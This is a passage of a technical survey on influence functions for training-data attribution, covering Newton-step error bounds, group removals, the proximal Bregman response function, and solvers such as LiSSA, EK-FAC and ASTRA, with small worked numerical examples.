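Earlier proofs that the Newton step is accurate assumed that the loss is strongly convex everywhere. Unpenalised logistic regression doesn't satisfy this, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty of strength λ makes the loss strongly convex, but the error bounds then contain 1/λ³, and the penalties used in practice are so weak that the bounds are too large to be useful.

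*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, ICML 2026) replaces this assumption with local conditions. Suppose the loss on the remaining examples has curvature of at least 1/C within a distance R of the point where the Newton step lands, and the change in the Hessian along the step alters the gradient by at most B. The gradient at the landing point is then no larger than B. If BC is less than R, the loss has a minimum within a distance BC of that point, because the curvature makes the loss rise further out. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model.

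They then worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. The table gives the results, without constants and logarithmic factors, for removing s of the n training examples when the model has p parameters. They assume s and p are both much smaller than √n.

| Distance between parameters | Average over random sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | sp/n² | (s² + sp)/n² |
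| Influence estimate and Newton step | (s + p)√(sp)/n² | (s² + p√(sp))/n² |

When the number of parameters p is much larger than the number of removed examples s, the influence formula's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about √(p/s). For one removal from a model with 100 parameters, it is about ten times larger. The size of the influence formula's error also agrees with the leverage formula. Removing a typical example from a training set of n moves the parameters by about √p/n, so an error of about p√p/n² is a relative error of about p/n, which is the average leverage.

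The Newton step is also more accurate than the influence function on random sets when s is much larger than p. On the worst sets of that size, both bounds are of order s²/n², so the result does not show that the Newton step is better there.

Random removals need a further correction because deleting a random tenth of the data lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, which rescaling one example at a time misses. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled estimate by n/(n − s) and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function. In their model, it is about as accurate as the Newton step for both random and worst-case sets. Experiments with 65,536 synthetic examples and with the film reviews matched this result for random removals, with both estimates much more accurate than the other two, especially when many examples were removed.

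Two small cases show what each correction does and where it fails.

| Estimate | Removing both near-duplicates | Removing 1, 1.5 and 2 from the five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Rescaled | −0.52 | −0.38 |
| Doubly rescaled | −1.04 | −0.94 |
| Newton step (exact here) | −1.56 | −0.75 |

The doubly rescaled estimate overshoots for the five numbers because both factors count each removed number's own share of the curvature. With thousands of examples and few parameters, this double counting is negligible. For the near-duplicates, the estimate is still too small because the pair supplies four-fifths of the curvature, but the second factor is calculated as if it supplied half.

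### Finding the most influential group

Some users want to find the group of a given size whose removal changes a result the most, for instance to check whether a published finding depends on a handful of data points. Trying every group is impossible, so the usual shortcut is to score each example once and take the highest-scoring ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this takes little compute, since the same scores work for any group size, but that it ignores interactions between examples.

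Hu and colleagues prove that selecting the examples with the highest individual scores can fail to find the most influential set in linear regression, even when every score is exact. A cluster of similar examples can have the largest joint effect even though each has a modest effect alone, so this selection misses it. They also study an adaptive method that removes the most influential example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats. This method handles cancellation between two examples if the most influential example belongs to the pair with the largest joint effect. It can still miss a cluster because it never reverses a bad first choice.

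The adaptive method found more influential groups than the one-pass method at every size tested, in linear regression, logistic regression and a two-layer network trained on MNIST. The network results are averages over five training runs, and they rely on approximations because the repeated retraining took so much compute. The paper also questions the linear datamodelling score (LDS), because it may favour methods that suit its assumption that effects add up.

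*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead adds a term for each pair of examples, derived from the curvature of the test loss, but leaves the predicted parameter shift unchanged. For the near-duplicates, this correction makes the estimate worse. On a test example with input 1 and target 0, removing both lowers the loss by 1.22. The influence formula predicts a fall of 0.49, and the extra term reduces that to 0.44, because it removes an error that had partly offset the larger error in the slope. In the paper's experiments, however, the term substantially improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9.

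### From convex models to neural networks

The leverage correction is exact only for quadratic losses, and the error rates in the table apply to logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. Koh and colleagues left open whether their correlations hold for neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaling only on logistic regression, though some of the inputs came from neural networks. The results from the two-layer network and the ResNet-9 support non-additive group effects more directly. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also argues that summed influence can hide structure within a group, but it compares its estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than ordinary retraining.

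Rescaling is feasible for networks because each example adds curvature to the Gauss-Newton Hessian in only a few directions. But a network with more parameters than examples may be able to fit every target exactly, and then only damping or weight decay keeps the leverages below 1. The size of the correction would therefore depend on λ, which is already hard to choose.

The local theorem on the Newton step also covers non-convex losses, but for those losses it guarantees only that some minimum lies near the point the step reaches. Training may end in a different minimum, as it did from a cold start in the two-valley example.

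Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, use a Newton-type step to make neural networks forget a class of training data. They update only the 10% of parameters most relevant to that class and hold the rest fixed. On five image and text benchmarks, this preserved up to 2.12 percentage points more accuracy on the remaining data than methods based on ordinary influence functions. Their error bound assumes that the loss is strongly convex throughout a region containing both the edited model and the retrained one, which nobody can verify without knowing the parameters that retraining would produce.

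## Unfinished training and the question influence functions answer

The influence formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but people usually stop training neural networks earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Retraining without an example then measures the combined effect of the removal and the extra training. Bae and colleagues found that this problem, along with differing starting points and damping, explains most of the disagreement in their networks. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

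### Stopping at 0.8

Suppose that training on 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 stops when the estimate is 0.8, before it converges to 1. The gradient of the average loss there is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so more training would raise the estimate. If we remove the 2 and train to convergence, the estimate goes to 0.75, a change of only −0.05. The change is small because finishing the training raises the estimate by 0.2, which nearly cancels the 0.25 decrease from removing the 2.

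The influence formula does not account for the extra training. At 0.8, the gradient of the loss on the 2 is −1.2, so the formula predicts a change of (1/5) × (−1.2) = −0.24. This is nearly five times the measured change, but close to the −0.25 due to the removal itself.

Extra training can reverse the sign of the measured change. If we remove the 1.5, the formula predicts a change of −0.14, but training to convergence on the other four numbers raises the estimate by 0.075.

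Yet if we remove each number in turn, the correlation between predicted and measured changes is exactly 1, because the extra training adds the same 0.2 to every result. Unfinished training lowers the correlation only if the added amount varies. In a neural network, it can vary from one removal to the next because retraining is noisy and the training paths diverge. It also differs between test cases, which matters if the correlation pools several of them.

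This may help explain why Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a network whose training loss was still falling. To account for unfinished training, they replaced the loss with a convex quadratic approximation around the current parameters. They note that, near a local minimum, the resulting score correlates with a Newton step taken after reducing the example's weight. Part of that step, −H⁻¹∇L, finishes the training and is the same whichever example we remove. This part can make the predicted sizes wrong without affecting the correlation.

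Someone who asks how the model would have turned out without the 2 may instead want to repeat the original run without it and stop after the same number of steps. If gradient descent started at 0 with a constant learning rate, it had covered 80% of the distance to the mean when it stopped. The same number of steps on the other four numbers covers 80% of the distance to their mean of 0.75 and ends at 0.6, a change of −0.2. The formula's −0.24 is also fairly close to this change, although it isn't the derivative for either comparison.

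### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues separate the sources of disagreement by setting up a chain of training problems between cold-start retraining and the influence estimate, each changing one thing about the previous one. In the table, θ⁰ is the original initialisation, θˢ is the trained model (finished or not) and ε is 1/n. B(θ) is a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, defined below, and G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian at θˢ. The last column gives the result of removing the 2 after training has stopped at 0.8, without damping (λ = 0).

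| Training problem | Objective | Start | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ) | θ⁰ | 0.75 |
| Warm start | L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ) | θˢ | 0.75 |
| Proximal warm start | L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | 0.75 |
| PBRF | B(θ) − εℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | 0.50 |
| Linearised PBRF | ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀG(θ − θˢ) − ε∇ℓₖ(θˢ)ᵀθ + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | 0.56 |

The warm-start gap is the difference between the first two solutions, which is zero for a strongly convex loss.

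The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes moving away from θˢ. For quadratic losses, early stopping has a similar effect, so Bae and colleagues suggest thinking of the proximal problem as a warm start that runs for a limited number of steps.

The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss L with B, which further training would not reduce. In the five-number example, this replacement moves the solution from 0.75 to 0.50.

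The linearisation error comes from replacing the network's outputs with linear functions of the parameters, and the losses with simple approximations around θˢ. The exact solution of the linearised problem is the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate,

θˢ + ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θˢ)

Finally, the solver error is the difference between this solution and the approximate one that an iterative algorithm returns. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA.

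They call the first three differences "gaps" because they think these separate correct answers to different questions, and they reserve "errors" for the last two, which they consider mistakes.

The sum of the five sizes is an upper bound on the total disagreement, since differences can cancel. In the example, the non-convergence gap is 0.25 and the linearisation error is 0.06, but the influence estimate is 0.19 away from the retrained value. The sizes also depend on the order of the steps in the chain. With damping of 0.2, the proximity gap in the example is 0.01, but it would be 0.06 if the switch from L to B came first.

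### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) needs a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved. Write zᵢ(θ) for the model's output on training example i and cᵢ(z) for the loss as a function of that output, so that ℓᵢ(θ) = cᵢ(zᵢ(θ)). The Bregman divergence between a new output z and the old output zˢ is

Dᵢ(z, zˢ) = cᵢ(z) − cᵢ(zˢ) − ∇cᵢ(zˢ)ᵀ(z − zˢ)

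This is how far the loss at z lies above its tangent at zˢ. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so if the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the output hasn't changed.

For squared error, the divergence is ½(z − zˢ)². It does not depend on the target, so it penalises any move away from the old prediction, even one towards the right answer. The usual classification loss behaves the same way. Bae and colleagues explain that, in both cases, minimising the divergence amounts to training on the old model's predictions instead of the real labels.

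The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) × [D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ] − εℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where each Dᵢ compares the outputs at θ with those at θˢ. The average of the divergences is the B(θ) in the table, and it holds the predictions on the training data near their old values. The second term rewards a higher loss on example k, and the third keeps the parameters near θˢ.

At ε = 0, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative, and both are zero at θˢ, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. With positive damping, the second penalty is above zero everywhere else, so θˢ is the only minimum. This is true no matter how early training stopped, because no term in the objective rewards fitting the real labels better.

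The optimality condition behind the influence formula therefore holds exactly at θˢ. To find the response, we also need the second derivatives of the objective there. The gradient of Dᵢ with respect to the parameters is

Jᵢᵀ [∇cᵢ(zᵢ(θ)) − ∇cᵢ(zᵢ(θˢ))]

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs. Differentiating again produces one term from the curvature of the network and one from the curvature of the loss. The first is multiplied by the difference in square brackets, which is zero at θˢ, so only JᵢᵀRᵢJᵢ is left, the same product that appears in the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Averaging it over the examples gives G, and the response is

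(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θˢ)

For retraining, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is a substitute for the true one, but for the PBRF it is exact.

In the five-number example without damping, the PBRF minimises

½(θ − 0.8)² − (1/5) × ½(θ − 2)²

The minimum is at 0.5, a change of −0.3. The formula gives −0.24, underestimating the change by a fifth because of the leverage error from removing a whole example.

The remaining four numbers have a mean of 0.75, so the PBRF's estimate of 0.5 fits them worse than 0.8 did. No warm-start retraining on those four numbers would move the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5. The PBRF does because it penalizes distance from the old prediction, 0.8, rather than from the data.

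### Measuring the five differences

Bae and colleagues measured the differences on models from logistic regression to a small transformer. They trained each network for a fixed number of passes through the data, then removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained. Cold starts used the original initialisation and ran for 50% longer than the original training, at first with the same batch order. Warm starts began from the trained parameters and ran for half as long as the original training. Both kinds of retrained model therefore had more training than the original.

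They compared solutions by the average distance between the models' outputs on the training data. This measure ignores parameter changes that don't affect those outputs. The table gives some of the results, which are comparable only within a row because the outputs have different scales.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
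|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer and Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

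Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. Penalised logistic regression meets the conditions of the formula, and all five of its differences are close to zero. In the neural networks, the three gaps are generally much larger than the two errors. An exception is AlexNet on MNIST, where the proximity gap is smaller than the solver error.

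The linearisation error was less clearly separated from the gaps for the transformer, the only language model in the experiment, where it was about a sixth of the smallest gap. The two-layer model trained for ten passes because it began to overfit after a few. Its largest gap was the non-convergence gap, which fits such a short training run.

These small errors alone don't show that influence estimates are accurate. Removing one example out of thousands should barely change the outputs, so an estimate of no change might also be very close to the PBRF. A better test is whether the estimates are larger for removals that have larger effects.

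### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues ran that test on a tenth of MNIST, using the change in loss on randomly selected test images. Each cell gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation with the influence estimates. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the network with two hidden layers.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
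| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The estimates follow the PBRF closely but show no consistent relation to either kind of retraining. With 20 pairs of values from two unrelated quantities, the Pearson correlation is above 0.44 or below -0.44 about 5% of the time. Most of the retraining correlations are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and there is little reason to interpret the negative ones. All the PBRF correlations exceed 0.44, though LeNet's Spearman correlation is only 0.52.

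The MLP result also appears in an appendix, where the cold-start Pearson correlation is −0.10 instead of −0.55 and the Spearman correlation with the PBRF is 0.91 instead of 0.99. Both sets of values support the same conclusion.

The same contrast appeared on Fashion-MNIST and two small regression datasets, where Pearson correlations were between 0.90 and 0.97 with the PBRF and between −0.11 and 0.16 with either kind of retraining. When Bae and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian in the formula instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the correlations with the PBRF were still between 0.85 and 0.98 on all four datasets.

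Part of the contrast comes from the choice of examples. Koh and Liang removed the most influential images, whereas these experiments removed random ones, most of which probably have effects too small to stand out from the noise in retraining. The low correlations are therefore fair for typical examples but don't contradict the 2017 result.

The PBRF is also much less noisy than retraining. At θˢ every Bregman divergence has zero gradient, so only the removed example moves the parameters at first. In ordinary retraining, each batch pushes the parameters in its own direction, even near a minimum. Bae and colleagues also used a tenth of the original learning rate to compute the PBRF for these networks, which makes the run even smoother. Influence estimates therefore correlate highly with the PBRF partly because it is less noisy, as well as because it more closely matches what they estimate.

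### Subtracting the extra training

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues removed the effect of extra training without changing the objective. They continued training twice from θˢ, once on the full dataset and once without example k, then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to θˢ. They call this two-stage leave-one-out retraining. In the five-number example, the two runs end at 1 and 0.75, so the difference is −0.25, close to the formula's −0.24.

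The table shows the Pearson correlations with influence estimates from the ordinary Hessian, for networks with two hidden layers. Concrete and Energy are the regression datasets.

| Data | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the extra training raised the correlation on every dataset. Both runs used the real labels and the ordinary training loss, so compared with the PBRF results, this is better evidence that influence estimates can predict the effect of removing data. The prediction still applies to a model that has already learned from the example, not to one that has never seen it.

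### Width, depth and training time

Bae and colleagues then varied the settings of one network trained on a tenth of MNIST. Widening its layers from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearisation error, which agrees with earlier findings that the outputs of wider networks are closer to linear functions of the parameters. Varying the depth from 1 to 15 layers had no strong effect on any of the five differences.

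Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Bae and colleagues suggest that weight decay makes the loss behave more like a strictly convex function.

Increasing the damping made the linear system easier to solve and kept the parameters closer to θˢ, so both the solver error and the linearisation error fell, but it also widened the proximity gap. Comparing the estimates with the PBRF would show the smaller errors but not the wider gap, because the PBRF includes the same damping as the estimate. Heavy damping can therefore make the estimates look accurate while moving them further from the results of retraining.

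Removing a larger group of examples sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, so the good match with the PBRF for single removals may not hold for large groups.

### Uses that don't need exact retraining

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining. Their example is finding mislabelled data. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in their MNIST subset, trained a network and ranked the images by self-influence (each image's effect on its own loss). Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions gave similar results, and both did much better than checking images at random.

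This supports the argument, since a person who inspects a suspicious image can see whether the label is wrong without knowing what retraining would do. But random checking is a weak baseline. Mislabelled images often have a high loss, so ranking the images by loss might work as well. Koh and Liang compared the two methods on a spam filter with 10% of its labels flipped, and influence functions beat ranking by loss. However, the filter used logistic regression, where influence estimates are accurate anyway.

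Other uses of influence estimates also start from an existing model. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions with short fine-tuning runs, for which the estimates only need to be accurate about small changes to the current model. Researchers can also use influence estimates to form hypotheses and then test them separately. In language models, the estimates indicated that training on "A is B" does little to teach "B is A", and later experiments confirmed this.

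Bae and colleagues go further and argue that the influence estimate can be more useful than retraining. When training is unfinished, they say, the effect of further training makes it harder to measure the effect of an example. This happened with the five numbers, where retraining to convergence gave a measured change of −0.05 when the effect was −0.25. But the problem comes from comparing models that trained for different lengths of time. Repeating the original run without the example, for the same number of steps, avoids this problem and still answers the question about retraining.

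### Never learning an example and unlearning it

The main objection is that many users do want to know what would have happened without the data, such as whether a model would still produce a certain answer if it had never seen a particular document. The PBRF starts with a model that has learned from the document and raises the loss on it while penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the remaining training data. The result may differ from a model that never saw the document, because the document may have shaped how the model handles other cases, including the predictions that the penalty protects.

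The difference is clearest when the model fits the removed example exactly. At ε = 1/n, the divergence for example k and its subtracted loss combine into a linear function of the output, and the loss gradient at the old prediction sets its slope. If that gradient is zero, the function is constant and the PBRF equals θˢ.

In the earlier example with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), the trained model fitted both targets exactly, so the PBRF for removing the second example leaves the model unchanged, and it still predicts 2 for (1, 0). Cold-start retraining without that example gave a prediction of 1. The PBRF can similarly miss the effect of removing an example that a network has memorised, showing almost no change even though the network would never have learned the example's content without it.

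When the fit is imperfect, the PBRF can also overestimate the effect of removing an example. If training stops at 0.8, removing the 2 gives a PBRF of 0.5, while training from 0 for equally long without the 2 would end at 0.6.

One of the uses that Bae and colleagues list is poisoning a model's training data, which succeeds only if retraining on the altered data produces the wrong prediction. Koh and Liang tested this on 591 images that a classifier of dogs and fish had classified correctly. For each test image, they chose one of the 1,800 training images and changed it imperceptibly, which flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591. They retrained only the top layer of the network, which is a convex problem, so their success is weak evidence that estimates matching only the PBRF would be good enough to poison a full network.

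Influence methods have worked less well for tracing facts to their sources than for finding mislabelled images, though tracing facts might also seem not to need exact retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which keyword search beat TrackStar, an influence method for language models, at finding training text that states a given fact. Success at finding mislabelled images therefore doesn't show that the PBRF suits other tasks, which need their own tests.

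### What agreement with the PBRF can test

The evidence suggests that influence estimates accurately approximate the PBRF, at least for single removals from small networks. There is less evidence that the PBRF answers the question users meant to ask. Bae and colleagues worked backwards from the influence formula to find a training problem that it approximately solves. Close agreement with the PBRF therefore shows that the linear approximation and the solver are accurate, but it can't show that damping, a warm start or replacing real labels with old predictions suits a particular purpose.

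The PBRF also depends on the damping λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, so each value of λ defines a different question. Bae and colleagues mostly used 0.001, and 0.01 for the transformer. A user with no reason to choose a particular λ can't justify preferring one of these questions over another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* introduces the PBRF as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. The PBRF does remove the assumption that training has converged, but only by replacing the training loss with another objective. Sindlinger and colleagues describe the standard repairs to the formula as moving its target away from the leave-one-out effect. That description is more useful for predicting retraining, because the three gaps are errors in such a prediction.

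The case for the PBRF is stronger when the aim is to improve the calculation. Comparing the estimates with the PBRF excludes the three gaps, so any remaining disagreement comes from linearisation or the solver. *Groups Don't Move as One* lists studies that have used the PBRF this way to evaluate language-model influence estimates and methods for inverting the curvature matrix. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the PBRF to networks that learn from graphs.

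## Approximating the inverse Hessian in large models

In the small networks that Bae and colleagues tested, solving the linear system inexactly caused very little of the disagreement with retraining. Larger models require cruder approximations to the inverse Hessian, and the resulting error can be much larger. Unlike the other sources of disagreement, this error shrinks when the user uses more computation on the same trained model.

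### A matrix too large to store

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 125 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 62 million gigabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁴ operations.

The influence formula doesn't need the inverse itself, only its product with a gradient. Write v for the gradient of the test loss and G for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the usual substitute for the true one. The task is to find the vector x that satisfies

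(G + λI) x = v

The matrix is symmetric, so the same x works for every training example, and the predicted change on removing example k is (1/n) × xᵀ∇ℓₖ. Explaining a single output therefore requires solving only one system, however large the training set is. Finding the most influential examples still requires the gradient of every candidate, which takes a full pass through the training data.

Multiplying a vector by G is much easier than inverting G. Automatic differentiation computes the product without writing out the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. Iterative solvers use such products to improve a guess x. They multiply x by G + λI, compare the result with v, and adjust x to reduce the difference.

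### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

Solving (G + λI)x = v is equivalent to minimising the quadratic function ½xᵀ(G + λI)x − vᵀx. Ordinary gradient descent is slow because each step partly undoes earlier ones. The conjugate gradient method chooses directions so that each step preserves the progress made along earlier ones. With exact arithmetic, it reaches the solution in at most as many steps as there are parameters, and it often gets close much sooner.

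Conjugate gradient relies on the matrix staying the same, so each step needs a matrix-vector product computed over the whole training set. If each step uses a random batch instead, the matrix keeps changing and the search directions are no longer conjugate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives this as the reason people usually prefer LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used.

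LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm) is based on the geometric series. For any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

The same series works for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. LiSSA therefore multiplies G + λI by a small number α, the step size, and adds up the series one term at a time:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ + α [v − (Gⱼ + λI) xⱼ]

Here Gⱼ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a random batch. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(μ + λ), apart from batch noise. The steepest direction limits α, because the error there grows if α(μ + λ) exceeds 2. The usual choice keeps α(μ + λ) below 1, so the error shrinks very slowly along flat directions.

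Suppose μ + λ ranges from 0.01 to 10 and α is 0.1. LiSSA then converges in one step in the direction of highest curvature, but in the direction of lowest curvature its error shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The correct solution multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1/0.01 = 100. The table shows the multiplier LiSSA gives instead if it starts from zero.

| Steps | LiSSA's multiplier | Multiplier with extra damping of 1/(αJ) |
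|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 83 |

The last column comes from an approximation for stopping after J steps:

[1 − (1 − α(μ + λ))ᴶ] / (μ + λ) ≈ 1 / (μ + λ + 1/(αJ))

Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. A user who sets λ to 0.001 but stops after 100 steps with α = 0.1 gets an estimate with damping of about 0.1.

Koh and Liang ran LiSSA for 5,000 steps, but even that doesn't guarantee convergence. Their implementation starts from the test gradient instead of zero, so before the first step the influence estimate is just the dot product of the test and training gradients. Random batches add noise, which LiSSA reduces by averaging several runs. The whole procedure must be repeated for each new test gradient.

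LiSSA's step size is hard to choose. In a search over powers of ten, the best value was 1 for a network trained on MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, and the linear datamodelling score (LDS) was very sensitive to the choice. In some published comparisons, LiSSA-based influence estimates did worse than plain gradient products. Such results are weak evidence against the influence formula, because LiSSA may have stopped far from the solution.

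### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with a simpler matrix that can be inverted directly. It first ignores all curvature between layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer.

Within a layer, let aᵢ be the inputs and gⱼ the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, before any activation function. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ. Each entry in the layer's block is therefore an average of products of two inputs and two output derivatives. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC improves, splits this average in two:

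average of (aᵢaₖ × gⱼgₘ) ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of gⱼgₘ)

The split would be exact if the inputs were independent of the output derivatives. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, but the two averages are matrices with only a million entries each. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of these two matrices determine those of the approximate block, which makes its inverse easy to apply.

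EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. Consider a layer with one weight and two data points, the first with input a = 2 and output gradient g = 1, and the second with a = 1 and g = 2. The squared gradient (ag)² is 4 for both points, so the curvature is 4, which is what EK-FAC gives. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

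The derivatives g are computed using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. With these labels, the average equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian for squared error and the usual classification loss. Using the real labels instead would give the empirical Fisher matrix, which can have the wrong scale. In practice, people sample only one label per input, which adds some noise.

The eigenvalue correction can't restore the curvature between layers. The earlier model that predicts the product ab shows what this can cost, because a and b belong to different layers. EK-FAC keeps only the Hessian's diagonal entries, b² and a². Its undamped prediction for removing the 2 from the five numbers is

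(1/5) × −(b²/b² + a²/a²) = −0.4

The approximation predicts a change of −0.4, twice the −0.2 that the full Hessian gives, while the true change is −0.25. With a chain of ten such layers, the prediction would be ten times the full-Hessian value. In this example every prediction is inflated by the same factor, but in a real network the error varies between directions and can also change the ranking.

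EK-FAC needs two further assumptions for convolutional layers, which apply the same filter at every position in an image. It assumes that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position.

The main advantage of EK-FAC is that it can be computed once per model and reused for every test case. For a fully connected network with p parameters and layers of equal width, storage grows in proportion to p and computation in proportion to p^1.5, compared with p² and p³ for the full matrix. But the estimate cannot easily be made more accurate by using more computation, because the errors come from the method's assumptions.

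### Using EK-FAC to speed up the solver

ASTRA, the method introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, starts with EK-FAC's answer and corrects it iteratively. Write P for the EK-FAC matrix. The recursion is LiSSA's with one extra factor:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ + α (P + λI)⁻¹ [v − (Gⱼ + λI) xⱼ]

P is a preconditioner. The expression in square brackets still uses the real Gauss-Newton matrix, so errors in P affect how quickly the recursion converges but not the solution it approaches. If P equaled G, the recursion's error would shrink by the same factor, 1 − α, in flat and steep directions.

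In the ab example at a = b = 1, EK-FAC predicts a change of −0.4. Ten undamped steps with α = 0.1 bring this to −0.22, close to the formula's −0.2. More steps would move the estimate closer to −0.2 and further from the true change of −0.25, because they don't correct the error that comes from removing a whole example.

The experiments compared ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings. Four used fully connected networks, on two small regression datasets and on 6,144-image subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A fifth repeated the Fashion-MNIST experiment with random labels on 30% of the images and only three passes through the data. The other two used a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images and a GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia.

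The ground truth for each setting came from retraining on 100 random halves of the training data, 10 to 100 times per half. This took 1,000 fine-tuned models for GPT-2, 5,000 networks for each image setting and 10,000 for each regression dataset. ASTRA ran for 200 steps, or 300 for GPT-2. Both methods used the same damping, so any difference in their scores comes from how accurately they solve the system.

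ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings with one trained model, and often reached 0.6 when the scores were averaged over models trained with different random seeds. The largest improvement was for the ResNet-9, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, though the 0.6 also includes the benefit of averaging over models. EK-FAC makes its extra assumptions in convolutional layers, so a more accurate solver should help most there.

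On Fashion-MNIST, solving the system accurately helped much more when the scores were averaged. A plausible explanation is that a single model's scores vary so much with the random seed that the benefit of a more accurate solution is hard to see. Numerical error and training randomness therefore can't be measured separately and added.

These results suggest that numerical error accounts for a large part of the disagreement in a convolutional network and a smaller part in fully connected ones. Even with a good approximation to the solution, an LDS of 0.6 is far from 1. A more accurate solver does not fix the other problems, including the damping, the reliance on a single minimum and the use of a derivative to predict the effect of removing half the data. The experiments were also small, and nobody has run the same comparison on a large model trained from scratch.

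### Why the flat directions matter

A further experiment tested which part of the solution produced the improvement. It used light damping of 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and kept only the part of x along directions with curvature above a threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. With LiSSA, the steep directions converged early, but the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress along flatter ones. ASTRA showed the same pattern to a much smaller degree. Stopping LiSSA early therefore discards information that helps predict retraining.

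The same concern applies to Arnoldi-based influence, which deliberately discards flat directions. The experiment's thresholds are approximate because it used EK-FAC's eigenvectors in place of the true ones, which would take too much computation to find.

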